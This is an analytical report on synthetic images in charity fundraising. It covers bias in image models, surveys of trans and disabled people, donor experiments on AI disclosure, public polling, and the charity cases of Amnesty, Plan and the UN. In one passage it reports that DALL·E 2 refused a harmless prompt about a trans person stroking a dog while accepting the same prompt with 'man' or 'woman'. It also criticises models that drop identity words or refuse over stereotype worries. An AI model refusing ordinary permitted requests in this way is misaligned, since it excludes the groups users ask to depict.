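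Tian and colleagues describe two more studies from the same period. In one, the equipment was sometimes more visible than the person using it. In the other, people with disabilities and health conditions helped write the prompts and found that the models defaulted to white people and produced inaccurate or tokenistic pictures.

The complaint about wheelchairs is still current, as the 2026 tests by Lichtenberg and colleagues showed.

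### Trans and non-binary people on warnings and refusals

Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, went further than most researchers by asking people what a model should do about its failures. They first checked 984 pictures from DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. About 12% of the pictures from prompts with the word "trans" showed or implied nudity, significantly more than from prompts that just said "man" or "woman". They then surveyed 35 people who were trans, non-binary or otherwise did not identify with the sex recorded at their birth, and interviewed four of them.

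The survey offered seven options. Respondents strongly disliked the idea of a model ignoring words such as "transgender" and drawing the rest of the prompt, even if it told the user or added a flag or a pin to the picture. They also gave a low average rating to a warning that the picture might be offensive, though some found it fairly acceptable. Interviewees worried that warnings would make people associate their community with offensiveness. Most respondents were unhappy with leaving the models as they were, but a few preferred it. The most popular option was to train models on more pictures of people like them, although some feared that a labelled collection of such pictures could be dangerous.

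Ungless and colleagues didn't ask about refusals, but they think respondents would have objected to those too, because so many spoke of the harm of not appearing at all. DALL·E 2 refused some of their prompts for a portrait of a smiling trans person stroking a dog on a couch, but accepted the same prompt with "man" or "woman". They suspect that "stroking" next to "trans" triggered the filter.

All the respondents knew something about AI, 30 of the 35 were white, and nearly all lived in North America, Europe or Australia. The models are long out of date, but the objection to removing people from pictures for their own protection applies whichever model does it. Some systems, such as GPT Image 2, now block ordinary scenes less often.

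### Giving the person control

Global health organisations have been looking for ways to share control of real photographs. For *Equitable imagery in global health* (2026), Cardoso Pinto, Koch and colleagues interviewed 19 people, mainly photographers, other artists and academics. They also surveyed 18 teenagers from Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town, who were taking an eight-month photography course.

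The interviewees wanted consent to be a conversation, with the form coming at the end. They thought people should be able to withdraw consent later, though they admitted this was hard once a picture was online. Some suggested that a review group look at pictures before publication. One warned that local photographers may also repeat stereotypes because they expect these to sell to Western audiences, which fits what Alenichev says about clients' briefs. Another worried that strict guidelines favour what is socially acceptable over what is really happening.

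Most of this evidence comes from people who make pictures, so it is weaker evidence of what the people in them want. The teenagers come from a place that such pictures often show, but they had chosen to study photography and attended workshops on its ethics. The interviewees' advice on consent nevertheless agrees closely with what contributors told Save the Children. The paper's warnings about AI come from the researchers, not the interviewees.

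Synthetic images can give people some control where photography can't. In 2023 the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn published "Exhibit A-i", an online exhibition about people whom Australia had held in detention camps on Manus and Nauru. Former detainees had given the firm statements for a legal case. When the case was discontinued, Jumbert writes, the lawyers looked for another way to publicize the statements and worked with an advertising agency to turn them into AI-generated pictures. The detainees had no means of taking pictures themselves.

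The detainees' words gave these pictures a much better basis than a fundraiser's guess about what a camp looks like. But a detainee who describes a room to a lawyer has real control over the picture only if she can look at it and correct details, such as how close together the beds were. In Jumbert's account, the lawyers and the agency make the pictures, and no detainee checks them. Jumbert also doubts that pictures that aren't real can document real events, since viewers may dismiss them. Publishing the statement next to each picture would help, because readers could then see which details came from the witness.

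Animation avoids part of this problem, because viewers don't mistake a drawn figure for a photograph. In a film like the one a survivor made with the charity Staying Put, the figure on screen doesn't have to resemble the speaker, so she can stay anonymous and still tell her own story. She can also ask for a scene to be redrawn without having to pose again, as she would for a photograph.

### What a model can learn without asking anyone

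A model that gets the fundraiser's request for a picture of a hungry child can't consult hungry families, but it can consider what people in similar positions have said. The women in Niger wanted people to see their children's hunger, and the participants who judged the picture of Peshawar wanted to see more of the city than dust. One picture can satisfy both groups by showing a child who is clearly hungry, in a recognisable home, with a mother who is doing something about it.

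Ungless's survey suggests that a model should keep the identity words a user has chosen. If someone asks for a disabled refugee or a trans woman in a shelter, and the model drops one of those words or refuses because it might draw a stereotype, it leaves the group out. The model should try to draw the person well and let the user correct the result.

When a request involves a real person, hiding their identity is usually the safer starting point, since a charity can reveal a name later but can't take it back. The model should still ask what the person wants, because some people want to be seen. For the homeless man, the Save the Children interviews suggest that asking whether he has seen this version of the picture, with the sign and any caption, is better than asking whether he has agreed. A dishonest user can lie in answer to either question, but an honest one may realise that the man agreed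 to something else, or that nobody has shown him anything.

A model also has to be cautious about generalizing from these studies, because many of the participants were students, academics or English speakers, and even they disagreed. If a women's group in Niger asks for a picture of malnourished children for its own appeal, the model should draw it without lecturing the group about dignity.

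## Experiments on donors and surveys of the public

The women in Niger who wanted people to see their children's hunger expected viewers to help. Since 2023, researchers have been testing what happens to donations when donors know that a model made the picture or wrote the appeal. Most of these experiments asked people how much they would give, and only a few had them give up any money.

### Sad faces that donors know are invented

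*Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023) reports three experiments with adverts showing children's faces. According to *From Pixels to Emotion or Fake it Till You Make It*, New Neuromarketing's summary for marketers, the faces looked sad and came from a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image model.

In the first experiment, people who knew that a face was false or AI-generated were less willing to donate. To find out why, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor, such as empathy. People who knew about the AI felt less empathy, and so expected to feel less guilty if they gave nothing. Lower empathy was also associated with a change in how they perceived the emotion in the face. These explanations are less certain than the main result, because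 an experimenter can control what people know about a face but not how much empathy they feel. Someone may report less empathy because they have already decided not to give.

The second experiment compared several motives for using AI images, and charities did better when they made an ethical motive obvious. According to New Neuromarketing, the most successful disclosure gave a reason along with the label: "AI-generated image. Help us protect children's privacy." Even so, people were less willing to give than when they saw photographs of real children. In the third experiment, however, people accepted AI images in extraordinary circumstances such as disaster relief, and the results were similar to those for real images. A routine winter appeal for hungry children probably wouldn't count as extraordinary.

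In *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, Baek, Kim and Kim (2024) showed 226 Americans a charity advert with a DALL·E 3 image of a recipient. Half saw a clear statement that AI had generated the advert, and the others saw no label. On seven-point scales, the statement lowered the advert's credibility from 4.19 to 3.56 and people's attitude towards it from 3.85 to 3.33.

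Both groups saw the same synthetic picture, so this result shows only what a charity loses by disclosing that its picture is synthetic. Kershaw's critics would want to know what the charity loses by using a synthetic picture instead of a photograph, which the experiment didn't test.

A second experiment, with 360 people, used an advert for the wildlife charity WWF. One version was labelled "Generated by artificial intelligence" and the other "Generated by a professional wildlife photographer", although an image model made the picture in both. The AI label again lowered credibility, but by less among people who thought of AI as human-like. Credibility fell from 5.82 to 5.22 among people well above average on this measure, and from 5.62 to 4.24 among those well below average. The second gap was more than twice as large as the one in the first experiment. The photographer label may explain part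 of it, since crediting a professional is a recommendation in itself. A charity that left off the label wouldn't get that benefit.

### Whether an explanation helps

*Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior*, a set of four studies from Jinan University in China, compared charity appeals labelled as designed by AI with appeals labelled as designed by humans. According to the 2026 summary of the data, people were less willing to donate to the AI-designed appeals because they suspected the charity of trying to manipulate them. The effect shrank considerably when the charity explained that AI reduced its overhead costs, such as promotion and administration, though how much this explanation helped depended on the size of the organisation.

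Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2026) found something similar in experiments that MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding* summarises. They first ran an appeal on Facebook with and without a note that AI had generated its image, and the note reduced clicks by about 25%. In later tests, people who learned that a charity used AI rated it as less sincere and more interested in financial targets. The penalty disappeared when the charity said that it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children".

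The penalty for disclosing AI use also depended on who was selling. People could pay any amount for a canvas bag, either to a company that passed the money to a children's charity or to the charity itself. Disclosure reduced the amount they paid the charity but not the amount they paid the company. People apparently expect a company to economise on its advertising but want a charity to put effort into appealing to them.

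These results favour charities that can honestly explain why they used AI. Many charities use synthetic images to save money, as Alenichev complained, and they can say so without losing much. A charity that says it used AI to protect children's privacy, when it only wanted a cheaper picture, is telling donors a second falsehood. A model that drafts the caption should therefore ask why the charity used AI, because the most effective explanation may not be true.

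Song and Song (2026) even found that when adverts included concrete predictions about the future, people considered AI-generated ones more credible than human-made ones and were more willing to donate. That may be because people trust computers to forecast. This advantage is unlikely to help much with a portrait of a hungry child, which contains no forecast.

### Experiments with money at stake

Saying you would donate costs nothing, so stated intentions are a doubtful guide to donations. In their third experiment, Baek and colleagues told 180 people that a few of them would receive a $2 bonus and could give any part of it to WWF. People who saw the AI label pledged $1.20 on average, about 25% less than the $1.61 pledged by people who saw the photographer label. The researchers later paid 36 bonuses, so each dollar pledged cost a participant about 20 cents on average.

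This result also contains an error. The paper reports standard deviations of $1.32 and $1.35, a measure of how widely the pledges varied, but the standard deviation can't be much more than $1 if every pledge lies between $0 and $2. The paper's significance test is consistent with the impossible figures, so the mistake is probably in the data or in the description of the scale, and the averages may be wrong too. Even as reported, the result was only just significant (p = 0.046).

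A larger set of experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025), tested who tells the story. Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business and colleagues at Renmin University of China gave 345 people an appeal for a fictional girl with a serious illness. The appeal came from either an AI or a human fundraiser, and was either in the first person or in the third. Each participant received 100 tokens to keep or donate, which the researchers later converted into real money. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* gives the average donations:

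| Fundraiser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

The AI raised 25 tokens more when it said "I", though Talhelm had expected that to seem strange. The human did better in the third person, by almost the same amount. The difference between the best AI appeal and the best human one is small enough to be due to chance.

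The second experiment, with 355 people, used a story about a bereaved student. It found that sympathy explained the pattern and found no sign that credibility did. The third, with 663 people, used a disaster appeal, and the pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group instead of a named individual.

This contradicts Baek and colleagues, who found that lower credibility accounted for the whole fall in donations. It also conflicts with the Jinan studies, in which Talhelm's participants suspected human fundraisers of more manipulation than AI ones. The results may differ because Baek's participants learned from the label that AI had made a picture, which affects whether the picture is evidence of anything, whereas Talhelm's learned that an AI was asking for the money. People may reasonably think a machine has less to gain from their donation.

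The tokens were also a windfall, and participants gave away between 45% and 75% of them. Few people would give away that much of their wages, so the experiment is better evidence of which appeal works best than of how much each would raise.

The result suggests that disclosure may not solve the problem of invented testimony. The AI's most effective appeal was an ill girl's story told in the first person, and the avatar Amina also speaks in the first person. All the participants knew that an AI was making the appeal. But readers can't learn from such a label whether the girl exists, so a charity would have to disclose that separately.

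### Charity Right's advertising test

During Ramadan in 2023, Charity Right compared Midjourney images with its own team's photographs in a real campaign. It ran Reddit ads for each country where it worked, using the same messages with both sets of pictures. According to Charity Right's *AI vs Team* (2023), the charity didn't label the AI images and deliberately left some mistakes in them to see whether Reddit users would notice.

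| | AI images | Team's photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions (times an advert appeared) | 486,901 | 342,247 |
| Clicks | 723 | 815 |
| Click rate as the charity published it | 0.21% | 0.24% |
| Click rate calculated from the counts | 0.15% | 0.24% |

The charity declared the photographs the winner. By its own counts, they won by much more than it reported, since people clicked on them 60% more often than on the AI images. The published rate of 0.21% equals the AI images' clicks divided by the photographs' impressions, so someone may have used the wrong number.

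However, the mistake could be in the counts instead. Charity Right also wrote that the AI adverts cost slightly more per impression and per click. If their click rate had been 0.15%, each click would have cost at least 60% more than a click on a photograph, so the published rate fits "slightly more" better.

A later account by Abbas differs from the blog. It describes a test on Meta, not Reddit, in which the two kinds of image had very similar click rates and raised almost the same amount, though it gives no sums. Abbas may be describing a different test from the same Ramadan, since fundraisers often advertise on several platforms at once. If it was the same test, the similar click rates don't match the counts in the blog, but the revenue could still have been almost the same if people who clicked on the less popular kind of image gave more each.

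Even with perfect records, this would be a weak experiment, because advertising platforms don't choose at random who sees which picture. Their delivery systems predict which users will respond to each advert and what it will cost to reach them, then adjust as responses come in. The two pictures may therefore reach different kinds of people, so a difference in response could come from the audience rather than the picture. Suppose that the first people to see the AI images argued about them in the comments. The system could count this as interest and show the images to more people who like arguing, few of whom would donate. The images would then get many impressions and a low click rate, even if ordinary donors liked them just as much as the photographs.

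The AI images appeared 42% more often, so the delivery was uneven. They also cost slightly more per impression, so the charity must have spent at least 42% more on them, although Abbas says the budgets were equal. The same worry applies to the Facebook test by Zhao, Zhou and Chen, unless they controlled who saw each version.

The real and AI-generated pictures also differed in the children's expressions. The charity wanted the AI children's expressions to match the message of each advert, and noted that its photographers couldn't get real children to switch emotions on request. With a generative model, a fundraiser can ask for a sadder child as many times as they like.

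A charity could run a better test by randomly assigning each postcode to one kind of picture and comparing the donations. This would measure giving directly, whereas a click may only mean that someone was curious or wanted to check whether the charity was a fraud. According to Charity Right, many Reddit commenters did suspect fraud because they expected a disclaimer and found none. An experiment on this scale is feasible, since Adena and Hager (2020) ran a nationwide one on Facebook for *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*

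The charity now uses AI images for quick tests and for adverts that introduce it to new people, and keeps real photographs for stories meant to build long-term trust. It therefore shows invented children to the people who know it least and have the least reason to trust it.

### An appeal that a Kenyan health worker controlled

The strongest evidence that a more respectful appeal needn't raise less money comes from a fundraising test that didn't involve AI. Amref Health Africa's British office sent two appeal packs to about 1,800 of its supporters. Patrick Malachi, a community health worker in Nairobi, made one. He took the pictures, told the story in his own words and made every editorial decision. Amref made the other with a professional photographer and wrote it in the charity's voice. The University of East Anglia reported that Malachi's pack raised more than the other, and 38% more than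 previous appeals.

David Girling, one of the researchers, said this "proves without doubt" that an appeal led by a participant can raise as much as one made by the charity. That claim is too strong for a single mailing. The university's announcement gives no sums, and few people can have donated. If each pack went to 900 people and one in twenty replied, each would have brought in 45 gifts, and one unusually large gift could have decided the result. The 38% figure is even weaker evidence, because earlier appeals went out at other times and for other purposes.

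The trial does count against the common belief among fundraisers that handing over control must cost money. It measured actual donations from supporters, which hardly any of the AI experiments did. One supporter welcomed the end of "the old paternalistic model of charitable donation". But the people on Amref's list had already chosen to support an African-led health charity, so they may have liked Malachi's pack more than the general public would.

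The result doesn't necessarily contradict Talhelm's finding that human fundraisers do better in the third person. Malachi was a health worker describing his community, not asking for help for himself, so he may have been persuasive in the way that a knowledgeable third person is. The two packs also differed in pictures, author and voice, so the trial can't show which of these mattered.

Nobody seems to have tested the most important comparison for a generative model, between a synthetic picture that the people depicted helped to make and one that a fundraiser generated alone. Amref's supporters said they valued hearing from Malachi directly. If readers knew that someone like him had written the prompt and approved the result, a synthetic picture might keep some of that value or none.

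### What the British public finds acceptable

Poll respondents judge the practice in general, without seeing a specific appeal. In a YouGov survey of 2,097 UK adults published in November 2026, 69% said it was unacceptable for charities to use AI to create fictional stories or images showing the kinds of people they help, and 12% said it was acceptable, according to Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026). Respondents opposed this use more than any other in the survey.

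People were much less hostile when the story was based on a real person's experience. For AI stories based on the experiences of people a charity had helped, with someone checking the content, 44% were opposed and 31% accepted the idea. This category includes a story based on a client's case notes, but not the newsletter editor's invented woman from Sudan. YouGov's question didn't say who would check the content, and many respondents probably imagined a member of staff rather than the client herself.

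The public also objected less to using AI for routine work. Drafting emails or images for fundraising campaigns drew 45% opposition, compared with 69% for creating fictional examples of the people a charity helps. Both questions mention images, so the difference presumably comes from the word "fictional" and from the pictures representing vulnerable people. Personalised appeals based on a donor's past gifts drew 59% opposition. In YouGov's *Bots for good?*, the most popular use was summarising research, which only 42% accepted.

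The question behind the 69% figure combined stories with images, so we can't tell whether people object more to an invented refugee's testimony or to a picture of her. About a fifth of respondents took neither side. The coverage doesn't mention a question about labelled images, or about images that spare a real abuse survivor from exposure. Arango's results suggest that a protective reason like this would soften some people's views.

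People may also behave differently from what they say in surveys. Talhelm thinks they may be more open to AI fundraising than they admit, because each assumes that everyone else dislikes it. His participants gave generously to an AI. But this doesn't show that they approved of charities using one, since people often respond to advertising methods they would rather nobody used.

### The incentive to hide AI use

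Several studies of written appeals found that AI helps as long as donors don't know about it. In *AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues, letters by a model and letters by people increased donations by similar amounts. The increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI was involved, even for letters that a person had written and AI had only edited. A fundraiser who discloses using a model to correct grammar may therefore lose as much in donations as one who discloses that it wrote the whole letter.

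In *AI-Generated Fundraising Campaigns*, Mansouri, Niessen-Ruenzi and Sepehri (2026) studied more than 117,000 campaigns on GoFundMe, a website where people raise money for themselves or others. Campaigns that read more like AI text raised more money. The writing may not be the cause, because people who write clearly may also have richer friends. But in an online experiment, AI-written campaigns also attracted more donations than human-written ones when donors didn't know AI had written them, and fewer when they did.

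AI text probably does well because it contains what donors respond to. When a team used ChatGPT to rewrite more than 900 medical appeals from GoFundMe, the new versions generally had more of the features associated with successful fundraising, according to Marquette University's *How AI can help and hurt when people fundraise for urgent medical needs* (2024). The original writers were ill or had an ill relative, and it would be unfair to blame them for wanting help.

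Disclosing the use of AI can reduce funding outside charity too. Wang and Liang (2026) found that projects using AI received less money after Kickstarter, a website for funding creative projects, began requiring them to disclose it. Kickstarter backers expect a product in return, so donors to a charity may react differently.

These results give fundraisers a financial reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose an appeal with a synthetic picture would raise £10,000 without a label, and a label would cut this by a quarter, as in the Facebook test. The charity gains £2,500 by leaving the label off, provided nobody finds out. If somebody does, the charity bears only part of the loss, because donors who have been fooled once become suspicious of every appeal, including those from other charities.

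People already suspect genuine pictures of being AI-generated. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read a news article with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% said AI had made it. Crediting the photographer reduced this only to 43%. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the publisher's newsletter, even when the picture was real.

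The experiment can't prove that the belief caused the lower interest. The researchers assigned the pictures at random, but people formed their own beliefs about them, and someone who distrusts the news may be quicker to suspect AI. Even so, the 47% is worrying, because a charity that finds a family, explains the appeal and gets their informed consent may still face an audience in which nearly half think the family is fake.

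Some evidence suggests that concealing the use of AI works less well than this. Chicago Booth reports that in tests by Talhelm's team, AI messages designed to pass as human performed worse than openly AI ones. Explaining why AI was used also removed the penalty in some of the experiments, which gives charities an easy alternative to silence. But even clearly labelled AI campaigns have attracted angry public comments, and a fundraiser who has seen those comments may decide not to disclose.

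A developer therefore can't rely on users to label pictures voluntarily, especially when the picture is persuasive. Legal duties to disclose can make concealment riskier. Automatic provenance marking doesn't depend on the fundraiser's honesty, but it helps platforms and journalists more than donors, who rarely inspect a file's metadata. A visible label reaches donors directly, although anyone can crop it off.

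### Why donors can't settle what the people depicted are owed

Charities owe donors honesty, and donors' preferences help to show what that requires. If 69% of the public object to fictional examples, a charity can't assume that its supporters wouldn't mind if it used one without saying so.

The people depicted have claims that don't depend on donations. If an experiment showed that donors gave twice as much when shown an unblurred photograph of the girl in Ituri, MSF would still have just as much reason to hide her face. If donors came to like synthetic pictures of children alone in the dust, the Somali refugees who said that such pictures shame families would still be right to complain. Charities kept using the famine appeals of the 1980s because donors responded well to them.

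The best reason to care about donors' reactions is that their money buys food and medicine. A charity that loses a quarter of its income by choosing a gentler picture may have to turn people away, and their needs matter at least as much as the dignity of anyone in a photograph. But the person harmed by a picture often isn't the one who benefits from it. Zara's son in Niger received treatment, but other mothers' children may appear in an appeal for a clinic in another district. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the experiments mostly measured intentions or very small sums, and the Amref trial found no loss from giving up control.

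A charity can use evidence about donors only to choose among pictures that are already fair to the people in them, because a picture that raises more money can still be unfair. Even if the edited photo of the homeless man doubled donations to a nearby shelter, he could object to the cardboard sign, and the user would still need to ask him.

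## How charities and stock libraries have used synthetic images

David Girling and Deborah Adesina examined 171 AI-generated images published by 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International, the World Health Organization and WWF. They also read more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. The University of East Anglia released their report, *Artificial Authenticity*, in March 2026.

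Nearly 70% of the images were photorealistic. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many of them showing children. Another 35 images concerned the environment and 32 concerned human rights. The charities had properly captioned 85% of the images as AI-generated, so more than half must have been both photorealistic and labelled as AI-generated.

### What the comments can show

Only 80 of the comments were about the cause, while 141 were about authenticity or the ethics of AI and 122 criticised the quality of the images. When a charity hadn't labelled its pictures as AI-generated, commenters investigated whether the pictures were real. Labelled campaigns were also criticised. Members of the public called it "ecocidal" for WWF Denmark to promote sustainability with an energy-intensive technology. Some commenters, however, welcomed AI as a way to avoid exploiting vulnerable people.

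Girling and Adesina conclude that AI draws attention away from the cause. They may well be right, but they didn't compare these comments with comments on real photographs. People also stray from the cause under ordinary charity posts, where they complain about executives' pay or argue about whether aid works. A fall to below 20% would be very serious if 90% of comments under photographs are about the cause, but much less so if the usual figure is 30%.

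The commenters were also self-selected, since most people who see an appeal write nothing, and those who do are probably more likely to have a complaint. According to Civil Society, the comments came from public threads where people had shared the images. If some of those threads began with a post attacking the use of AI, the replies would naturally be about AI.

*When charities use AI images, the public stops talking about the cause* (2026) notes that the study didn't measure whether the images led to fewer donations. This weakens one of the study's most quoted conclusions, that donors often reject synthetic images because they want an "authentic witness" more than they want to protect the subject's privacy. Commenters may never have given to these charities, and some donors may not have commented.

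The image collection also has weaknesses. It averages ten images per organisation, but a single charity that had made forty would account for almost a quarter of the total, and its taste would strongly affect the results. The 85% disclosure rate probably overstates how often the sector labels AI images, because labelled images are easy to find and the researchers could have missed convincing ones without labels.

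Girling and Adesina also think the many images of poverty reflect a persistent belief among charities that audiences respond only to poverty. But charities that work on poverty would show it in photographs too, so counting themes can't establish whether AI is undoing the progress charities have made in how they portray people. A better test would be to check who appears in the pictures and what they are doing. In the University of East Anglia's earlier study of newspaper adverts, 21% of the people shown were children, down from 42% in 2005–06, and 20% of the images showed professionals or leaders from the global South, such as doctors. If synthetic images contained more lone children and fewer doctors than that, it would be good evidence that AI was undoing this progress.

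### How many charities use them

Girling and Adesina looked for charities that used AI images, so their study can't show how common the practice is. The Saltways, a British film company, surveyed 116 people who work in communications or fundraising for UK charities and interviewed 11 people in depth between November 2025 and January 2026. Bracegirdle (2026), in *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery*, gives these results:

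| Use of AI images | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Using them regularly | 3 |
| Using them occasionally | 16 |
| Tried them and stopped | 18 |
| Considering them | 10 |
| No plans to use them | 64 |

Almost half of those who had tried AI images had stopped. Emma Bracegirdle, who co-founded The Saltways, takes this as a sign that the problems outweighed the benefits. She may be right, but the 18 who stopped may include people who typed a few prompts, disliked the results and went back to their photo library, as well as people whose supporters complained.

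Bracegirdle's company sells films and animations to charities, and cheap AI images compete with both. She notes that charities often use AI to protect people's anonymity, then recommends an animated film that her company made with the domestic abuse charity Staying Put. The film is a good example because the survivor whose story it tells helped choose the visual style and plan the scenes. Bracegirdle's commercial interest is a reason to check her interpretations against the numbers, though not to doubt that 19 respondents were using AI images.

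The survey also found that 56% of those using AI images don't label them consistently. Bracegirdle (2026), in *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven’t Told Anyone*, restates this as "not labelling" them. Bracegirdle, in *AI-generated imagery in the charity sector…we need to talk*, instead describes organisations with no consistent labelling policy, and infers that most users are presenting invented pictures without acknowledgement. The figure combines respondents who labelled rarely or never with those who had no policy, according to Charity Digital, so it may include charities that label every picture.

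The 56% can't be a share of all 19 users either, because 10 of 19 is 53% and 11 is 58%. It could be 9 of 16 or 10 of 18, so one different answer could have moved it by about six points. It still suggests that many charities publish AI images without labels, which is another reason to think the 85% in *Artificial Authenticity* is too high.

Cordy reports in *AI-Generated Imagery Guidelines for Charities* that charities with ten or fewer staff had the highest rate of regular AI image use. Only three respondents used AI images regularly, so one or two people's answers could account for this. The finding is still plausible, because a small charity is less likely to have a photographer or a designer. Sadki argues that banning AI images would hurt small local organisations most. He says social media algorithms give little visibility to the stories of groups that can't post pictures constantly,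 while large organisations would go back to staged photographs. His own foundation uses AI images, so he has an interest in the matter.

Respondents most often said they used AI images to protect people's privacy, especially that of children and abuse survivors. Bracegirdle replies that replacing a real person with a generated one doesn't protect them, because the new figure comes from decades of potentially biased pictures. This reply conflates privacy with stereotyping. Showing a generated face instead of a survivor's own protects her privacy and makes her safer, even if the generated face is a stereotype that the charity still has to deal with.

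Many fundraisers won't know how to do that. Most respondents had heard that AI can reinforce stereotypes, but only about one in five had read any research on it. A model's suggestion to add a parent or a recognisable home to a picture of a hungry child may therefore be new to the user.

### AI use that charities don't notice

The survey probably misses some uses of AI, because staff don't always think of them as AI. In her interviews, Bracegirdle found people using AI tools to widen photographs, change the lighting and remove backgrounds, which they saw as quite different from generating an image. She objects that the person in the photograph never agreed to the changes, or to having their picture uploaded to software that might train on it.

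Some of these edits are more serious than others. Brightening a dark photo changes little about what it shows, but widening one requires a model to invent whatever was outside the frame. If a designer widens a portrait of a woman in a refugee camp to fit a banner, the model may add rubbish, more tents or a crying child. The charity would then be showing an identifiable woman in surroundings that never existed, perhaps without anyone on its staff noticing. Bracegirdle adds in *The sector that stands to win or lose on AI imagery* that individual employees often make such decisions quietly, in programs they already use every day.

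Sometimes synthetic images appear in a charity's adverts without anyone at the charity deciding to use them. In October 2026 the National Trust, a British heritage charity, paused all its TikTok adverts after AI-generated ones appeared in its name. The charity blamed an automated TikTok feature, according to Civil Society's *National Trust pauses TikTok ads after AI content ‘error’* (2026). One marketing specialist said the charity's head office had previously told staff that AI was banned. The adverts only invited people to become members, but the same feature could add synthetic images of refugees to a refugee charity's campaign. Advertising platforms should leave such features off until the charity turns them on.

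### Amnesty, Plan and the United Nations

*Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering in the age of images* (Jumbert, 2025) draws on eighteen months of early conversations with large humanitarian organisations. Most said they never intended to use synthetic images, because their credibility depends on authentic ones. Jumbert thinks the reaction to Amnesty's synthetic images of Colombian protests has so far served as a precedent.

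Amnesty used synthetic images in 2023 to illustrate a report on police violence. It had a good reason not to show real protesters, because facial recognition software can identify individual people in a photograph of a crowd. But the picture of riot police holding a screaming girl showed an event that never happened. Although it was labelled as synthetic, anyone who wanted to dismiss the report could point to it. Amnesty could have protected protesters by blurring their faces in real photographs, which would still have given readers evidence.

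Plan International's Dutch arm released its film against child marriage the same year. The generated characters included the girl with a black eye, the pregnant teenager and an older man. Plan's privacy argument is stronger than Amnesty's, because blurring may not hide a girl from people in her village. The credibility problem Amnesty faced is also less serious for Plan, because its film campaigned against a practice and didn't accuse a particular person or government.

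The main objection to the film is that it relies on stereotypes. A bruise, a pregnancy and an older man are signs viewers already associate with child marriage, and they leave out girls whose marriages look ordinary from outside. Plan could also have used adult actors, who can agree to play a part and whom nobody would mistake for real victims if the credits named them. A spokesperson told Down that by 2025 Plan had adopted guidance advising against using AI to depict individual children. Plan may have done so because it had come to agree with the critics, or only to avoid more criticism. The spokesperson still defended the purpose of the 2023 film, which remained online that October, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025).

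For a Halloween appeal, the Norwegian organisation A Drop in the Ocean published a synthetic close-up of a refugee girl in Greece, with a note saying that it had used AI to protect the real children. Jumbert points out that the organisation's ordinary photographs generally show refugees from behind or at a distance. It therefore already had a way to protect children, and AI allowed it to show a face as well. Privacy is a good reason not to use a real girl's face, but it doesn't explain why the appeal needed to show a face.

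The UN's video had the weakest justification of the three. It combined AI-generated "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict with the Burundian woman's testimony. When the UN withdrew it, a peacekeeping spokesperson called it an improper use of AI that might endanger "information integrity". The spokesperson also said that the UN had made the video more than a year earlier with a fast-evolving tool and remained committed to supporting victims through "innovation and creative advocacy".

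The tool's age is a poor excuse, because a better tool would have made the invented testimony more convincing. Innovation doesn't justify generating a witness either. The video mixed real footage with generated scenes, so a viewer who learned that the woman was artificial would have good reason to doubt the rest. Survivors of wartime rape often face disbelief already, and a film made on their behalf shouldn't give people another reason to doubt them.

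### If the images had been drawings

Each organisation could have asked an image model for an openly drawn style, or hired an illustrator. This would have answered some of the objections:

| Case | What a drawing would have changed | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Readers wouldn't take it for a photograph of an arrest, even if someone reposted it without the label | The scene would still be invented, so it couldn't support the report's claims |
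| Plan | The film would protect real girls equally well without suggesting that a camera had been there | The black eye and the older man could be just as stereotyped |
| UN | Viewers could tell the re-enactments from the real footage | The woman's testimony would still be invented |

A drawing would have helped Amnesty most, because the main complaint was about credibility. Readers know that a drawing isn't a photograph and that the illustrator may not have been present. It would have helped the UN least, because a drawn woman's account of a rape that nobody reported would still be false testimony. Viewers might even assume that the drawing was meant to hide a real survivor's identity.

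Bond's *Artificial Authenticity* reports that photorealistic images attracted the most scrutiny and backlash, while clearly stylised ones tended to be better received. This offers some support for using drawings, but the photorealistic images may also have had more distressing subjects. A picture of a starving child, in any style, could cause more anger than a picture of a forest. To separate the effects of style and subject, researchers would have to show people the same scene as a drawing and as a photorealistic image.

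Openly artificial pictures can still reach a large audience. Jumbert cites "All Eyes on Rafah", an AI-generated illustration about the war in Gaza that people shared very widely in 2024. She says such illustrations leave little doubt that they are artificial. The picture's reach suggests that an image doesn't have to look like a photograph to get attention, though the shares don't show that it raised money or changed anyone's mind.

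When a user asks for a photorealistic picture of an abuse survivor, a model can suggest a drawing instead. If the user insists on photorealism, the model has a good reason to ask where the picture will appear and whether viewers will learn how the user made it. A drawing still wouldn't have satisfied WWF Denmark's critics, who objected to the energy that AI tools use, or photographers who were losing work.

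### What the stock libraries sell

Charities can also buy synthetic pictures generated by others. Alenichev collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty (PetaPixel's article said "hundreds") from social media campaigns by individuals as well as NGOs, so the total isn't a count of charity images. The collection included children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek.

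Searches for terms such as "poverty" produced dozens of similar pictures on Adobe Stock and Freepik, two large libraries that sell licences to use images. One was captioned "Photorealistic kid in refugee camp". A licence for another, whose caption described a "Caucasian white volunteer" giving a medical consultation to "young black children in African village", cost about £60. Benest found a picture of a mother and child amid "the chaos of war in Africa", which the seller recommended for awareness campaigns, although the café behind them was undamaged.

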